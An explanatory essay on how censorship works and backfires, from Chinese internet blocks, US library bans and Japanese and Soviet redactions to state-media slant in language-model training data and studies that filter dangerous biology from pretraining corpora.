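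Unlike Instagram's users, who knew what they were missing, most people behind China's firewall have never read the foreign newspapers it blocks. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested what happens when such people get access. Their experiment ran from 2015 to 2017 with university students in Beijing. The number of students is 1,400 in *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, and 1,800 in Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views*, which describes an earlier version of the paper. Chen and Yang randomly assigned students either to go on as before or to receive free access to the uncensored internet.

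Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information, so the researchers also gave some of them a temporary incentive. According to Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, these students could earn $2.50 for each quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. The payments stopped after four months, but the students continued to spend 3.4 minutes a week more on leading foreign news sites than those who had received only free access. By the end, 23 percent of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month to keep their access.

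Only a few minutes of reading a week went with large changes in the students. The American Economic Association reports that they knew more about current events, were gloomier about the economy and more sceptical of the government, and were more likely to plan on leaving China. "We need to tell people where to look," said Yang, who concluded that researchers had thought too much about the supply of information and too little about the demand for it.

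The students passed on little of what they learned. A censor can tolerate a few well-informed people if they don't inform many others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every ten informed students inform two more, who pass on information at the same rate. Starting from ten students, the total is 10 + 2 + 0.4 and so on, or 12.5. If every ten informed nine more, the total would reach 100. Chen and Yang fitted a model of this general kind to their data and concluded that Chinese censorship might survive even if many citizens gained access to the uncensored internet.

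Random assignment makes this study stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Instagram study. But students at Beijing universities are a small and unusual part of the Chinese population, and are presumably more curious about foreign news than most. If so, access alone would have even less effect on other people in China.

The two studies are broadly consistent. The Open Technology Fund, which supports anti-censorship tools, points out that Instagram's users could have downloaded a VPN earlier, but they did so only when they lost access to something they already used.

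### Banned books in American libraries

Readers don't need special software to find another copy of a book that an American school district has banned. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) examined library loans in 38 states from January 2021 to June 2022. School districts and public libraries had banned 468 of the books in the data. The study focused on the 25 titles with the most bans, which often dealt with race, gender or sexuality, and compared them with 349 books on other subjects that people had borrowed about as often before the bans.

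Average loans of the 25 banned titles rose by 14.9 percent after the bans, while loans of the comparison books rose by 0.8 percent. After allowing for the month, the state and the title, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues estimated that the bans raised loans by 12 percent over the six months after a title's first ban. Even in states that had banned no books, loans of these titles rose by 11 percent.

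For the other 443 banned books, the estimated effect was about 1 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. Authorities had banned about 80 percent of the 468 titles only in mass removals of eight or more books, in which no single title stood out. Among the top 25, loans rose by about a quarter for books that people discussed a lot on Twitter and did not change detectably for the rest. Bans can therefore increase demand for a book, but in these data they did so for only a small minority of banned books.

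Twitter's role is somewhat uncertain. The researchers counted tweets over the whole period, including the months after the bans, so some people may well have tweeted about a book because they had just borrowed it. The researchers did check that Twitter discussion of the banned books was not already growing faster than discussion of other books before the bans.

A more serious weakness is that the loans are totals for whole states, so they don't show what happened in the libraries that removed the books. A ban might have stopped pupils in one district from reading a book while increasing demand for it in the next town. Records from the Seattle Public Library, which include age groups, are the best evidence on children, though only on children whose library still lent the books. After bans elsewhere in the country, children in Seattle borrowed the banned titles about 19 percent more than comparison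 books, and most of the increase came from children who had not recently borrowed anything on race or gender.

Unlike the Instagram block, the bans did not lead readers to other material. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found no increase in loans of similar books or of other books by the same authors. A likely reason is that people who got a VPN to reach Instagram could then also reach thousands of other blocked sites, while library users who borrowed a banned book could already borrow everything else in the library.

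The bans may also have helped Republican candidates raise money. In Republican-leaning states with bans, small donations to Republican House candidates rose by about 30 percent relative to donations to Democrats. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. If the bans did cause the rise, a politician can gain from campaigning for a ban even when more people read the book.

### East German viewers with a second source

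In 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans were leaving for the West, and the state's television news censored its coverage of the crisis. Many viewers could also receive West German television. In *Sometimes less is more*, Gläßel and Paula (2020) compared weekly surveys of viewers' approval of state television with the daily content of West German news programmes in the weeks before that autumn's revolution. Viewers turned against the censored coverage when conflicting reports from the West showed them it was wrong. "News falsification" in the paper's full title refers to viewers checking the state's news and finding it false.

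Ordinary people were collating the two versions at home, which took no skill and almost no effort because both arrived on the same screen every evening. The main weakness is the timing, because East Germans had many reasons to be angry that autumn. The researchers could not randomly assign who saw which report, so they had to separate the effect of the coverage from that of the crisis itself. The survey also measured approval rather than action.

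Gläßel and Paula warn that when an honest newspaper leaves out a story because nobody can confirm it, readers who then find the story elsewhere may take the omission for censorship. Campaigners can encourage that suspicion. The backlash depends on why readers think the story was left out, which may have little to do with the actual reason.

### Visible and invisible cuts in Japan

Japan went from marked to unmarked deletions within about ten years, under two sets of censors. Before and during the Second World War, the censors worked for the Home Ministry, which also ran the police. After the war, they worked for the American-led occupation of 1945 to 1952. According to the Library of Congress (2018), the occupation removed pornography, communist advocacy and praise of militarism, among other things.

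Prewar Japanese magazines were full of what printers called *fuseji*, symbols that took the place of missing type. A cross, circle or box usually stood for one character, so readers could count how many were missing. *Subversion und Verstümmelung* ("subversion and mutilation"), Havranek's (2023) study of the monthly *Chūō Kōron*, traces the practice to an 1868 newspaper that replaced the two characters of the last shogun's name with two boxes, though few readers can have had trouble working out the name.

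Editors put these symbols in themselves to keep the ministry from banning a whole issue, because a ban was expensive. When the ministry banned the October 1929 issue of the magazine *Bungei Shunjū* over two indecent stories, its owner, Kikuchi Kan, put the loss at 5,000 to 10,000 yen, between a quarter and a half of what the company was worth. Editors had once been able to discuss doubtful passages with officials in advance, but in the publishing boom of the late 1920s the ministry no longer had the staff for it. Unsure what would pass, editors used crosses heavily, and one page that Havranek reproduces has 56 of them.

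Some publishers helped readers fill the gaps. The translator Morita Sōhei published a *Decameron* with missing passages and then a supplement containing the missing words, which the authorities banned only after it had come out. Other publishers issued the missing words as lists of "misprints", and one magazine replaced words with numbers that readers could decode using a table of Japanese syllables. Publishers advertised some books as free of *fuseji* and others as having many, to suggest that they contained something worth hiding.

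Jonathan Abel's *Redacted* (2012) reports that more indexes of banned books circulated in Japan, and more passages were crossed out, at the height of state censorship than at any other time. Abel stresses that censorship produces texts as well as destroying them. Nobody measured what readers did, so it is unclear whether the marks made them search for the missing text. The supplements show that somebody expected to find buyers, but stricter censorship would produce more crosses and more lists of banned books even if readers ignored both.

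The ministry disliked the marks. It prohibited them in 1885 without seriously enforcing the rule, then prohibited them again in 1936 and enforced the ban. The occupation authorities went further, telling the editor of an evening paper in Hiroshima in a September 1946 memorandum that newspapers must show no trace of censorship, including inked-over words, unnatural gaps or any mention of the subject (Chugoku Shimbun, 2024). Censors rejected an article on a banned striptease because it quoted the theatre manager's excuse that the show's contents were being censored.

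The literary critic Etō Jun argued in the 1980s that this hidden censorship did more harm than the open censorship before the war, which at least let people argue about its limits. Havranek replies that the prewar officials had never wanted to be open, and that they tolerated the crosses only because they were convenient and got rid of them when they could. Havranek is right about the officials' motives, but Etō could still be right about the effect on readers, who could see from the crosses that text had been cut whether or not the ministry approved of the marks.

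Havranek could count the crosses because they were printed on the page. Between 1926 and 1936, they appear in 23 percent of *Chūō Kōron*'s articles with titles about elections and the political system, 29 percent of those about the conflict in China and 41 percent of those about "crisis". Nobody could make such a count from newspapers of the occupation without the censors' own files. Research on the occupation's censorship began with a book in 1969, a delay Havranek attributes to secrecy. By contrast, collectors had begun listing works banned by Japanese governments as early as 1911.

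### What authors stop writing

After the 1929 ban, Kikuchi dismissed his chief editor and ordered his staff to avoid bans at all costs. The ministry never banned another issue of *Bungei Shunjū*, and between 1933 and 1939 it objected to only five passages. But the magazine had moved sharply to the right and was supporting the war in China, so counting cuts would understate the effect of censorship on it.

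Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, tried to measure this kind of loss for an entire country. They built a database of the members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750 and their publications, and noted whose works the Church had censored. At first the censored authors were better scholars than the uncensored ones. Over time the Church censored less, and the difference in quality shrank.

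One explanation is that gifted people had moved into safer subjects, and the researchers built a model of how knowledge grows to estimate how much this mattered. It works roughly like this:

1. Scholars produce either compliant work, which the Church accepts, or non-compliant work, which it may censor.
2. Each generation learns from the books it can get. Censoring non-compliant books leaves the next generation with fewer such ideas to build on.
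3. Censorship also makes non-compliant work less attractive, so more people choose the compliant kind.
4. The researchers fit the model to the database and then compare the result with a version of Italy in which the Church censors nothing.

According to the Stockholm School of Economics' summary, censorship lowered the average Italian scholar's publications by 43 percent, and the move to compliant work accounts for half of that. Collation recovered God's lament in the Talmud because somebody had once written it down, but no search for suppressed copies could recover work that scholars never wrote because they chose safer subjects.

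The 43 percent figure is a model estimate, not a count of missing books. No uncensored Italy exists for comparison, and Italian scholarship may have declined for other reasons that a model of two kinds of work would misattribute to the Church. The direction of the effect is much more credible than its exact size. The even split between lost books and changed careers is also uncertain because it depends on how the model represents a scholar's choice of subject.

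### When removal provokes a search

Censorship can backfire in several ways that people often treat as one. In American libraries, more people read some of the books after they were banned. In East Germany, viewers thought worse of the censor. In China, fewer people used Instagram after it was blocked, but more people reached other forbidden sites. A censor who cared only about Instagram could still call the block a success.

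The best-supported condition for a backlash against censorship is that people notice it. Both the library loans and the East German surveys suggest this, although neither study randomly assigned who would notice. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, an earlier draft of their article, Hobbs and Roberts (2017) cite Roberts's finding that making information even slightly harder to get greatly reduces how much of it people consume, particularly when they are unaware of the censorship.

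How people respond to censorship also depends on whether they already valued what they lost. The Instagram users who stayed had received more likes and comments than those who gave up. The Beijing students were not in the habit of using the blocked sites, and access alone had little effect on them. People also have less reason to get around a block when a substitute is available, and the Chinese government has encouraged domestic sites that replace the foreign ones it blocks.

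The evidence that suddenness matters is weaker. Hobbs and Roberts think a sudden block interrupts people mid-conversation and gives them an immediate reason to find a way around it. They contrast this with Google, which the Chinese government slowed down for years before blocking it completely in 2014, perhaps to wean people off it. That is a plausible reading of the government's motives, but Hobbs and Roberts had no gradual block of Instagram to compare with the sudden one.

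A modest inconvenience can deter many people from seeking out censored material when they do not feel its loss sharply. By Hobbs and Roberts's rough calculation, an internet user in Hong Kong, where Twitter was open, was about 65 times as likely to tweet on a given day as one in mainland China, where using it required a VPN. Other differences between the two places are unlikely to explain the whole gap. In APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, Roberts describes this reliance on inconvenience as both the system's strength and its weakness, since in a crisis people find the effort worthwhile. Heavy punishment would presumably deter many of them even then.

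Removal works best when it is gradual, unnoticed and tedious to get around, especially if people never had the material.

All of these findings concern people. A language model in training cannot look for a missing text, because the training program alone determines what text it receives next. Interrupting a habit or visibly redacting a passage therefore cannot prompt the model to search, as it can with human readers. Censorship can still provoke a backlash among the model's users, for instance when the model visibly refuses to answer them. The Italian result also affects the model itself, through the corpus, because a developer cannot train on books that authors were too frightened to write.

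## Censored encyclopedias and the models trained on them

Encyclopedias connect the history of expurgation to AI more directly than most books do. Censors care about them because people treat them as authoritative, and developers train models on them because they cover a wide range of subjects in orderly prose. A government's cuts can therefore affect a model whose developer had no part in the censorship. Cuts to a printed encyclopedia, at least, should be unusually easy to spot, because every entry has a fixed place and other entries refer to it.

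### Beria and the Bering Sea

*Knowledge Is Power* (Vladimirsky, 2019) describes the Great Soviet Encyclopedia as an attempt to combine universal knowledge with ideological values. The encyclopedia included a flattering biography of Lavrentiy Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police. Subscribers already had the volume when the Soviet leadership declared Beria an enemy in July 1953, four months after Stalin died.

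Early in 1954 the publisher sent subscribers a letter and replacement pages. The letter, as quoted in Time magazine, recommended using "scissors or a razor blade" to remove pages 21 to 24 of Volume V and the portrait between pages 22 and 23. A translation in iBookBinding's *Soviet Censorship Bookbinding Tutorial* also includes an instruction to leave a margin and paste the new pages onto it. The new text was mostly about the Bering Sea, whose entry grew about tenfold and gained four photographs.

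Other accounts differ in small ways. Abraham Brumberg, who edited a US government journal on communism, gives the volume as II and mentions the Bering Strait, and the Los Angeles Times' *When Facts Become Fiction* (1991) says the owners were "ordered" to make the cut. The quoted letter is better evidence on both the volume and the wording. A recommendation from a Soviet state publisher was presumably hard to ignore, but it is unclear how many subscribers followed it.

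If people had only torn out the entry on Beria, they would have removed two leaves, and the page numbers would have jumped from 20 to 25. The publisher therefore needed replacement text that filled exactly four pages and belonged at the same point in the alphabet, which ruled out most subjects. "Bering" fit because it shares its first four letters with "Beria" in both Russian and English. A reader who compared the new entry on the Bering Sea with the entry on another sea might have found its length suspicious.

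Cross-references cause a different problem. If an entry on Georgia in another volume referred readers to "Beria", they would find the Bering Sea where his entry should be. To prevent this, the publisher would have had to replace every reference to his entry in the volumes it had already sent out. A novel doesn't have this problem, because its readers don't know that a particular scene should be on a particular page.

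The letter also alerted every subscriber to the removal, but someone who later bought the volume second-hand, with the new pages neatly pasted in, might not have noticed it.

Leaving something out of a new edition is much easier than removing it from an existing one, because the publisher typesets every page again. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stalin's purges omitted in new Soviet encyclopedia* (1982) reports that the encyclopedia's newest edition had cut all mention of Stalin's mass purges. Readers could discover the omission only by comparing the edition with other books.

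### The Qing imperial library

The Qing dynasty, whose Manchu rulers had conquered China in the seventeenth century, expurgated on a far larger scale. In 1773, scholars working for the Qianlong emperor began to compile the *Siku quanshu*, or "Complete Library in Four Treasuries". It was a collection of whole books rather than an encyclopedia, and in some ways it resembles a training corpus. According to History of Information, the editors gathered more than 10,000 manuscripts, chose 3,461 works for the library and destroyed about 3,000 that they considered anti-Manchu. Copyists wrote out some 800 million characters by hand.

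Qiu (2019), in *Discussion on the Issue of Revising the Books during Compiling Siku Quanshu*, finds that the editors revised almost all the works they selected. They changed names from other languages, and they corrected or deleted words they suspected of breaking a taboo. They changed names throughout the histories of the Liao, Jin and Yuan dynasties, all founded by northern peoples.

Passages about the Jurchen, the Manchus' ancestors, were especially sensitive. CrossAsia, a German library service for Asian studies, reproduces the start of a chapter that was submitted for further examination, probably because it called the Jurchen barbarians and described them as "fond of stealing".

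Scholars find most of these changes by comparing the library's version of a work with an older copy. The *Old History of the Five Dynasties* is a harder case because the original is lost. Qing officials reconstructed it from passages in Ming dynasty works. The historian Kang Peng, cited by China Daily (2026), calls the result "messy and incomplete" and says it contains material from elsewhere. The historian Chen Yuan began studying the Qing version in the 1930s. He compared it with the *Cefu yuangui*, an encyclopedia from 1013 that quotes the lost history at length, and found places where the Qing editors had replaced insulting words for northern peoples. Like Chuck Hansen with his stapled photocopies, Chen detected changes without a complete original.

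### Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia

The Chinese government has blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia since May 2015. Most people in mainland China instead use Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia run by the search company Baidu. Its editors must register under their real names, and every edit goes through review before it appears. On sensitive subjects such as national leaders, editors may cite only government media.

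In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) asked how censorship affects software that learns from an encyclopedia's text. Baidu Baike had no entry on the "June 4th Incident", the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, and when they tried to create one on the "June Fourth Movement", the site automatically returned an error. But Baidu Baike had 16 million entries in 2019, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, which made it attractive as training text.

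The study uses word embeddings, which here represent each word as a list of 300 numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Software adjusts the numbers so that the arrows for words used in similar contexts point in similar directions, which puts "purse" closer to "handbag" than to "airplane". Yang and Roberts used two sets of embeddings that other researchers had already trained with the same method, one on each encyclopedia.

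They then measured how favourably each set represented ten political subjects:

1. For a subject such as elections, they collected the 50 words closest to "election" in each set of embeddings and kept those that meant roughly the same thing or a kind of it. For dissidents and historical events they simply used the names.
2. They measured the angle between each of these words and two lists of other words, one positive and one negative. The cosine of the angle is 1 if two words point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
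3. A word's score is its average cosine with the positive list minus its average cosine with the negative list. With invented numbers, a word that averages 0.30 with "stability" and its synonyms and 0.20 with "chaos" and its synonyms scores 0.10.
4. They subtracted the average Wikipedia score from the average Baidu Baike score and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary from word to word.

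By convention, a result of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A negative result means Baidu Baike is less favourable than Wikipedia. The first column of results uses words from Communist Party propaganda, such as those for stability and chaos, and the second uses a general dictionary of positive and negative words.

| Subject | Propaganda words | General words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
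| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Protests and petitions | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |

Most of the results go in the direction Yang and Roberts expected, though several of the smaller ones could be due to chance. Embeddings trained on the party newspaper *People's Daily* differ from Wikipedia's in a similar way.

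The 0.50 for people the party denounces is odd because it suggests that Baidu Baike portrays them more favorably than Wikipedia does. Yang and Roberts think Baidu Baike probably contains too little about these people for the software to learn a clear association. To check, they counted how many pages in each encyclopedia linked to the 18 people on their list. Chinese Wikipedia had more links for two thirds of them, despite being a sixteenth of the size. Cross-references can therefore reveal removals in an online encyclopedia, which has no page numbers to skip.

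The method is also better at measuring slanted text than missing text. Yang and Roberts could compare only words that appeared in both sets of embeddings, so they could not have included a name that censors had removed completely.

### Effects on a headline classifier

Yang and Roberts next tested whether the embeddings affected a practical tool. They labelled about 5,000 ordinary Chinese headlines as positive, negative or neutral and used them to train programs to classify headlines by tone. Some programs used Baidu Baike's embeddings and others used Wikipedia's, but all were trained on the same headlines and labels. The researchers then tested the programs on more than 12,000 Google News headlines that contained the political words. The main results leave out the neutral headlines, which were hard to classify.

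Overall accuracy was almost the same. The best of three types of program got 82.8 percent right with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6 percent with Wikipedia's. But the two sets of embeddings led to different mistakes. With Baidu Baike's, all three types rated headlines about freedom and about protests more negatively, and headlines about people the party praises more positively, than they did with Wikipedia's. Ratings of headlines about social control or surveillance did not clearly differ.

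In one headline, Taiwan's president Tsai Ing-wen hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The human label was positive, but the simplest type of program rated the headline negative with Baidu Baike's embeddings and positive with Wikipedia's. Sometimes the Wikipedia version was wrong instead. A headline that asked whether freedom was to blame for cancel culture had a negative human label, and only the Baidu Baike version rated it negative.

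Better programs reduced some of these differences. For headlines about freedom, the gap with the best type of program was less than a third of what it was with the simplest, but for headlines about people the party praises, the gap stayed the same. This is an early result from tools far simpler than a language model. These embeddings represent a word with the same numbers in every sentence, while a language model takes the rest of the sentence into account.

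### Different authors and readers

Yang and Roberts accept that they can't separate censorship from the other differences between the two encyclopedias. Baidu Baike's contributors mostly live in mainland China, and many of them might write favorably about the party even if nobody reviewed their edits. Chinese Wikipedia presumably relies much more on people in Taiwan, Hong Kong and elsewhere.

Some of that difference is a result of censorship, which influences who becomes an editor and what editors know. Censorship has also affected Chinese Wikipedia. Yang and Roberts cite a study of an earlier block, in 2005, which found that even users outside the mainland contributed less afterwards because they had fewer readers. So Chinese Wikipedia is not an uncensored original in the way that the Munich manuscript is for the Basel Talmud, and nobody made Baidu Baike by cutting passages out of it.

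In June 2023 a former director of Wikimedia Russia launched Ruwiki, a copy of Russian Wikipedia that its editors then changed to comply with Russian law. In *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025) checked 1.9 million articles and compared the changed ones with the exact versions Ruwiki's editors had started from.

Ruwiki's editors had changed only 1.75 percent of the articles, but those articles accounted for 14.2 percent of Russian Wikipedia's page views. Another 0.92 percent of the articles were unavailable. About 44 percent of the changes concerned territory, sanctions or terminology connected with Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Editors moved places from "Donetsk Oblast" to the "Donetsk People's Republic" and removed words such as "invasion" and "war". They also stripped 5,042 articles of a label that told people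 to edit with caution.

If someone trained one model on Ruwiki and another on the article versions it copied, the original writers' views could not explain a difference between the models, because both sets of articles began as the same text. Trokhymovych and colleagues did not run this experiment. Ruwiki's founder has announced plans to train language models on the site, though presumably not to measure the effect of its changes.

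### State media in the training data of large models

*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) looked for similar effects in large language models. It defines "censorship bias" as the result of training a model on text that remains after state censorship, including deletions, alterations and self-censorship. According to a summary by Lantern, the researchers put the same questions to seven American models in Simplified Chinese characters, used in mainland China, and in Traditional characters, standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Every model showed the bias on at least one measure. Answers to the Simplified questions tended to be more neutral and less opinionated, and to resemble censored text more closely.

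Comparing two scripts of one language is cleaner than comparing Chinese with English, but the scripts still have different writers and amounts of text. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) found that most models also answered questions about regional vocabulary correctly more often in Simplified characters. A shortage of Traditional terms in the training data may partly explain this.

The most extensive study, *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, including Roberts, appeared in the July 16, 2026 issue of *Nature*. The researchers started with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed Chinese government scripts and about 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, for long passages that matched these articles word for word.

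Matches appeared in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword.

The training data of commercial models is secret, so the researchers tested what the models had memorised. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state material. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. The models were therefore probably trained on the state material.

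To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion weights and very little Chinese in its original corpus. They gave different copies of the model different Chinese text:

- newspaper articles scripted by the government
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from the same years
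- random web pages without the state material

After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 percent of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. After training on 64,000 documents, the copy given web pages agreed that China was an autocracy, while the copy given scripted articles answered that it was a democratic country.

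This experiment is the best evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers chose the text and could compare the results. It may exaggerate the effect in ordinary training, because the new articles came at the end of training, and text that a model sees late tends to influence it more. Waight and colleagues also do not know how closely their procedure resembles that of commercial developers.

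For commercial models, researchers compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that the people judging them could not tell which language GPT-3.5 had used. Nine research assistants picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, about what guessing would produce. The result was similar when a language model judged answers to questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

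The researchers then extended the test to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to favour the government more, relative to answers in English.

These models are now old, but Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the main tests on newer ones and found the same pattern. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The newer models also completed far more of the state media phrases than the older ones. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern across countries for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

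The comparisons between languages have the same weakness as the comparison between encyclopedias, because people who write in different languages may have different views with or without state media. A company's region also affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules, and *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* warns that outsiders can hardly separate the three. Waight and colleagues agree that each of their results could have another explanation, and they rely on the combination. Together, the results are persuasive evidence that state media have an influence, but they don't show how much of the difference between languages comes from state media.

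Control over the developer probably has a larger effect than the text a model is trained on, at least on whether the model answers at all. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compares models from China with foreign ones on 145 political questions. The models from China refused more often, and this gap was larger than the gap between questions in Chinese and in English.

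### Removed text and added text

Waight and colleagues' training experiment added articles that the state had written. It did not remove articles that the state disliked, so it is better evidence that models inherit propaganda than that they inherit cuts. Still, the two can have much the same effect on a model that learns from how often things appear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus has 100 documents about a protest, of which 50 criticise the government and 50 defend it:

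- If censors remove 40 of the critical documents, 10 of the remaining 60 are critical, or about 17 percent.
- If the government instead publishes 200 more documents in its own defence, 50 of 300 are critical, also about 17 percent.

A slanted answer therefore does not show which of these happened. The difference matters more when the removal is complete, because a model can still learn facts from ten critical documents but not from none. However, an event missing from Baidu Baike will often appear elsewhere in a large model's corpus, so an inherited removal is more likely to slant answers in one language than to leave the model with no information about the event. Measuring the effect directly would require comparing two large models that differ only in whether their training data included the censored passages, and none of these studies did that.

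Text can also disappear from a corpus without any censor. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages for training models, for state media, defined broadly to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Outlets under government editorial control produced 39 percent of the English pages from these media in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. The sharp rise at the end came mainly from independent publishers telling web crawlers to stay away, while controlled outlets mostly kept their pages open.

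The publishers were trying to keep control of their work, but the remaining pages tilted towards governments. The effect on English should be limited, because state media of every kind made up only about 0.2 percent of English pages in 2025. In Uyghur they made up 17.8 percent, and more than half of that came from controlled outlets. Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every year. With the 2022 classification, the rise in English is from 33 to 82 percent.

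### What a developer can notice

A developer may have no reason to suspect any of this. In the headline test, Baidu Baike's embeddings were slightly more accurate than Wikipedia's with all three types of program, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen the censored encyclopedia. Checking where documents come from does not help much, because only 12 percent of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to state material came from a known government or news site. A blocklist of such sites would have missed most of them. Readers of the Soviet encyclopedia could tell from the page numbers and alphabetical order where the Beria entry should have been, but web pages collected for training have no such order to reveal what is missing.

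A developer can still detect some inherited removals. Yang and Roberts found missing entries by looking for names they already knew, and Trokhymovych and colleagues found changes by comparing Ruwiki with its source. Asking a model the same question in two languages can also reveal a slant. All of these methods require a second version of the text or a suspicion about a particular subject, so they work poorly for a removal that nobody has thought to look for.

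At least one developer has acted on such a suspicion. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose makers filtered Russian web pages for state propaganda. They had outside evidence, including the European Union's ban on several Russian state outlets since March 2022 and a Latvian regulator's blocking of related websites. They argue that Russian pages on certain topics probably give only the official view because of "legal suppression of the alternatives". Their filter can reduce the share of text that gives that view, but it can't supply the articles that Russian law stopped people from publishing.

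## Experiments that train models without chosen knowledge

Researchers have made the comparison missing from the encyclopedia studies, using knowledge they chose to remove. They train one model on a full corpus and another of the same design on an expurgated copy, then give both the same tests. A historian of the Basel Talmud could make an equivalent comparison only with an uncut edition from the same press and two groups of readers who had read no other book.

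### Leaving out documents on dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make models that know little about biological weapons but are otherwise normal. They trained several from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included many more scientific papers and examples of following instructions. The computing contract for this work was $476,000.

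They built their main filter, a blocklist, in three steps:

1. A language model went through 15,231 papers on dangerous biology and listed technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text.
2. The same model checked whether each term was relevant by itself. The researchers then dropped terms that were too common in harmless biology papers, which left 6,178.
3. A program flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms.

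The strictest version of the filter deleted every document the program flagged, which was 8.42 percent of the web documents, or about 35 million. In milder versions, a classifier checked the flagged documents and restored some. Even the version that used the most computation added less than 1 percent to the computation needed to train a model.

The blocklist caught 98 percent of the relevant documents in a labelled test set, but also many irrelevant ones. Its terms include "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "immunosuppressive therapies", and a web page on transplant medicine could easily contain two of them. Deleting such a page repeats the mistake of the censor who struck *talmud* from a prayer, though he worked on one book at a time. When the researchers set the classifier to remove only documents it rated more likely dangerous than not, it removed 0.94 percent of the web documents. By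 that standard, about eight of every nine documents the blocklist deleted were harmless.

To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent right, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. In a second test, a program measured the probability the model gave each answer, without showing it the four options together, and took the most probable as its choice. Guessing would score 25 percent on either test.

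| Filter | Dangerous biology, options visible | Dangerous biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. When the options were visible, the models did better, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions. A short list of candidates also helped researchers recover deleted nationalities from redacted documents.

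The general tests cover school and university subjects, common sense and reading. Filtering hardly changed the average, and most of the apparent improvement in the last two rows comes from a single test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The researchers also checked whether the filtered models were merely unfamiliar with the question format. Extra practice with harmless multiple-choice questions raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about two points each, so the gap between them remained.

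### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained pairs of models on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text. They describe the models' size only as "medium".

Anthropic's filtering lowered the model's score on dangerous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing alone would score 25 percent, so the model's score above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which Anthropic reports as a 33 percent reduction. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist reduced their model's score above chance on a multiple-choice test by about 42 percent. The two teams used different questions, so the results don't show that a blocklist works better than Anthropic's classifier.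 Anthropic found no significant drop in general knowledge, natural science, programming or prose.

Anthropic tried six kinds of classifier, and the best on its test documents was a large language model given written rules about what counts as harmful. Running that model over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team mainly used a much smaller one trained on labelled examples. It then added the large model as a second check. Surprisingly, the resulting filter slightly raised the score on dangerous questions instead of reducing it.

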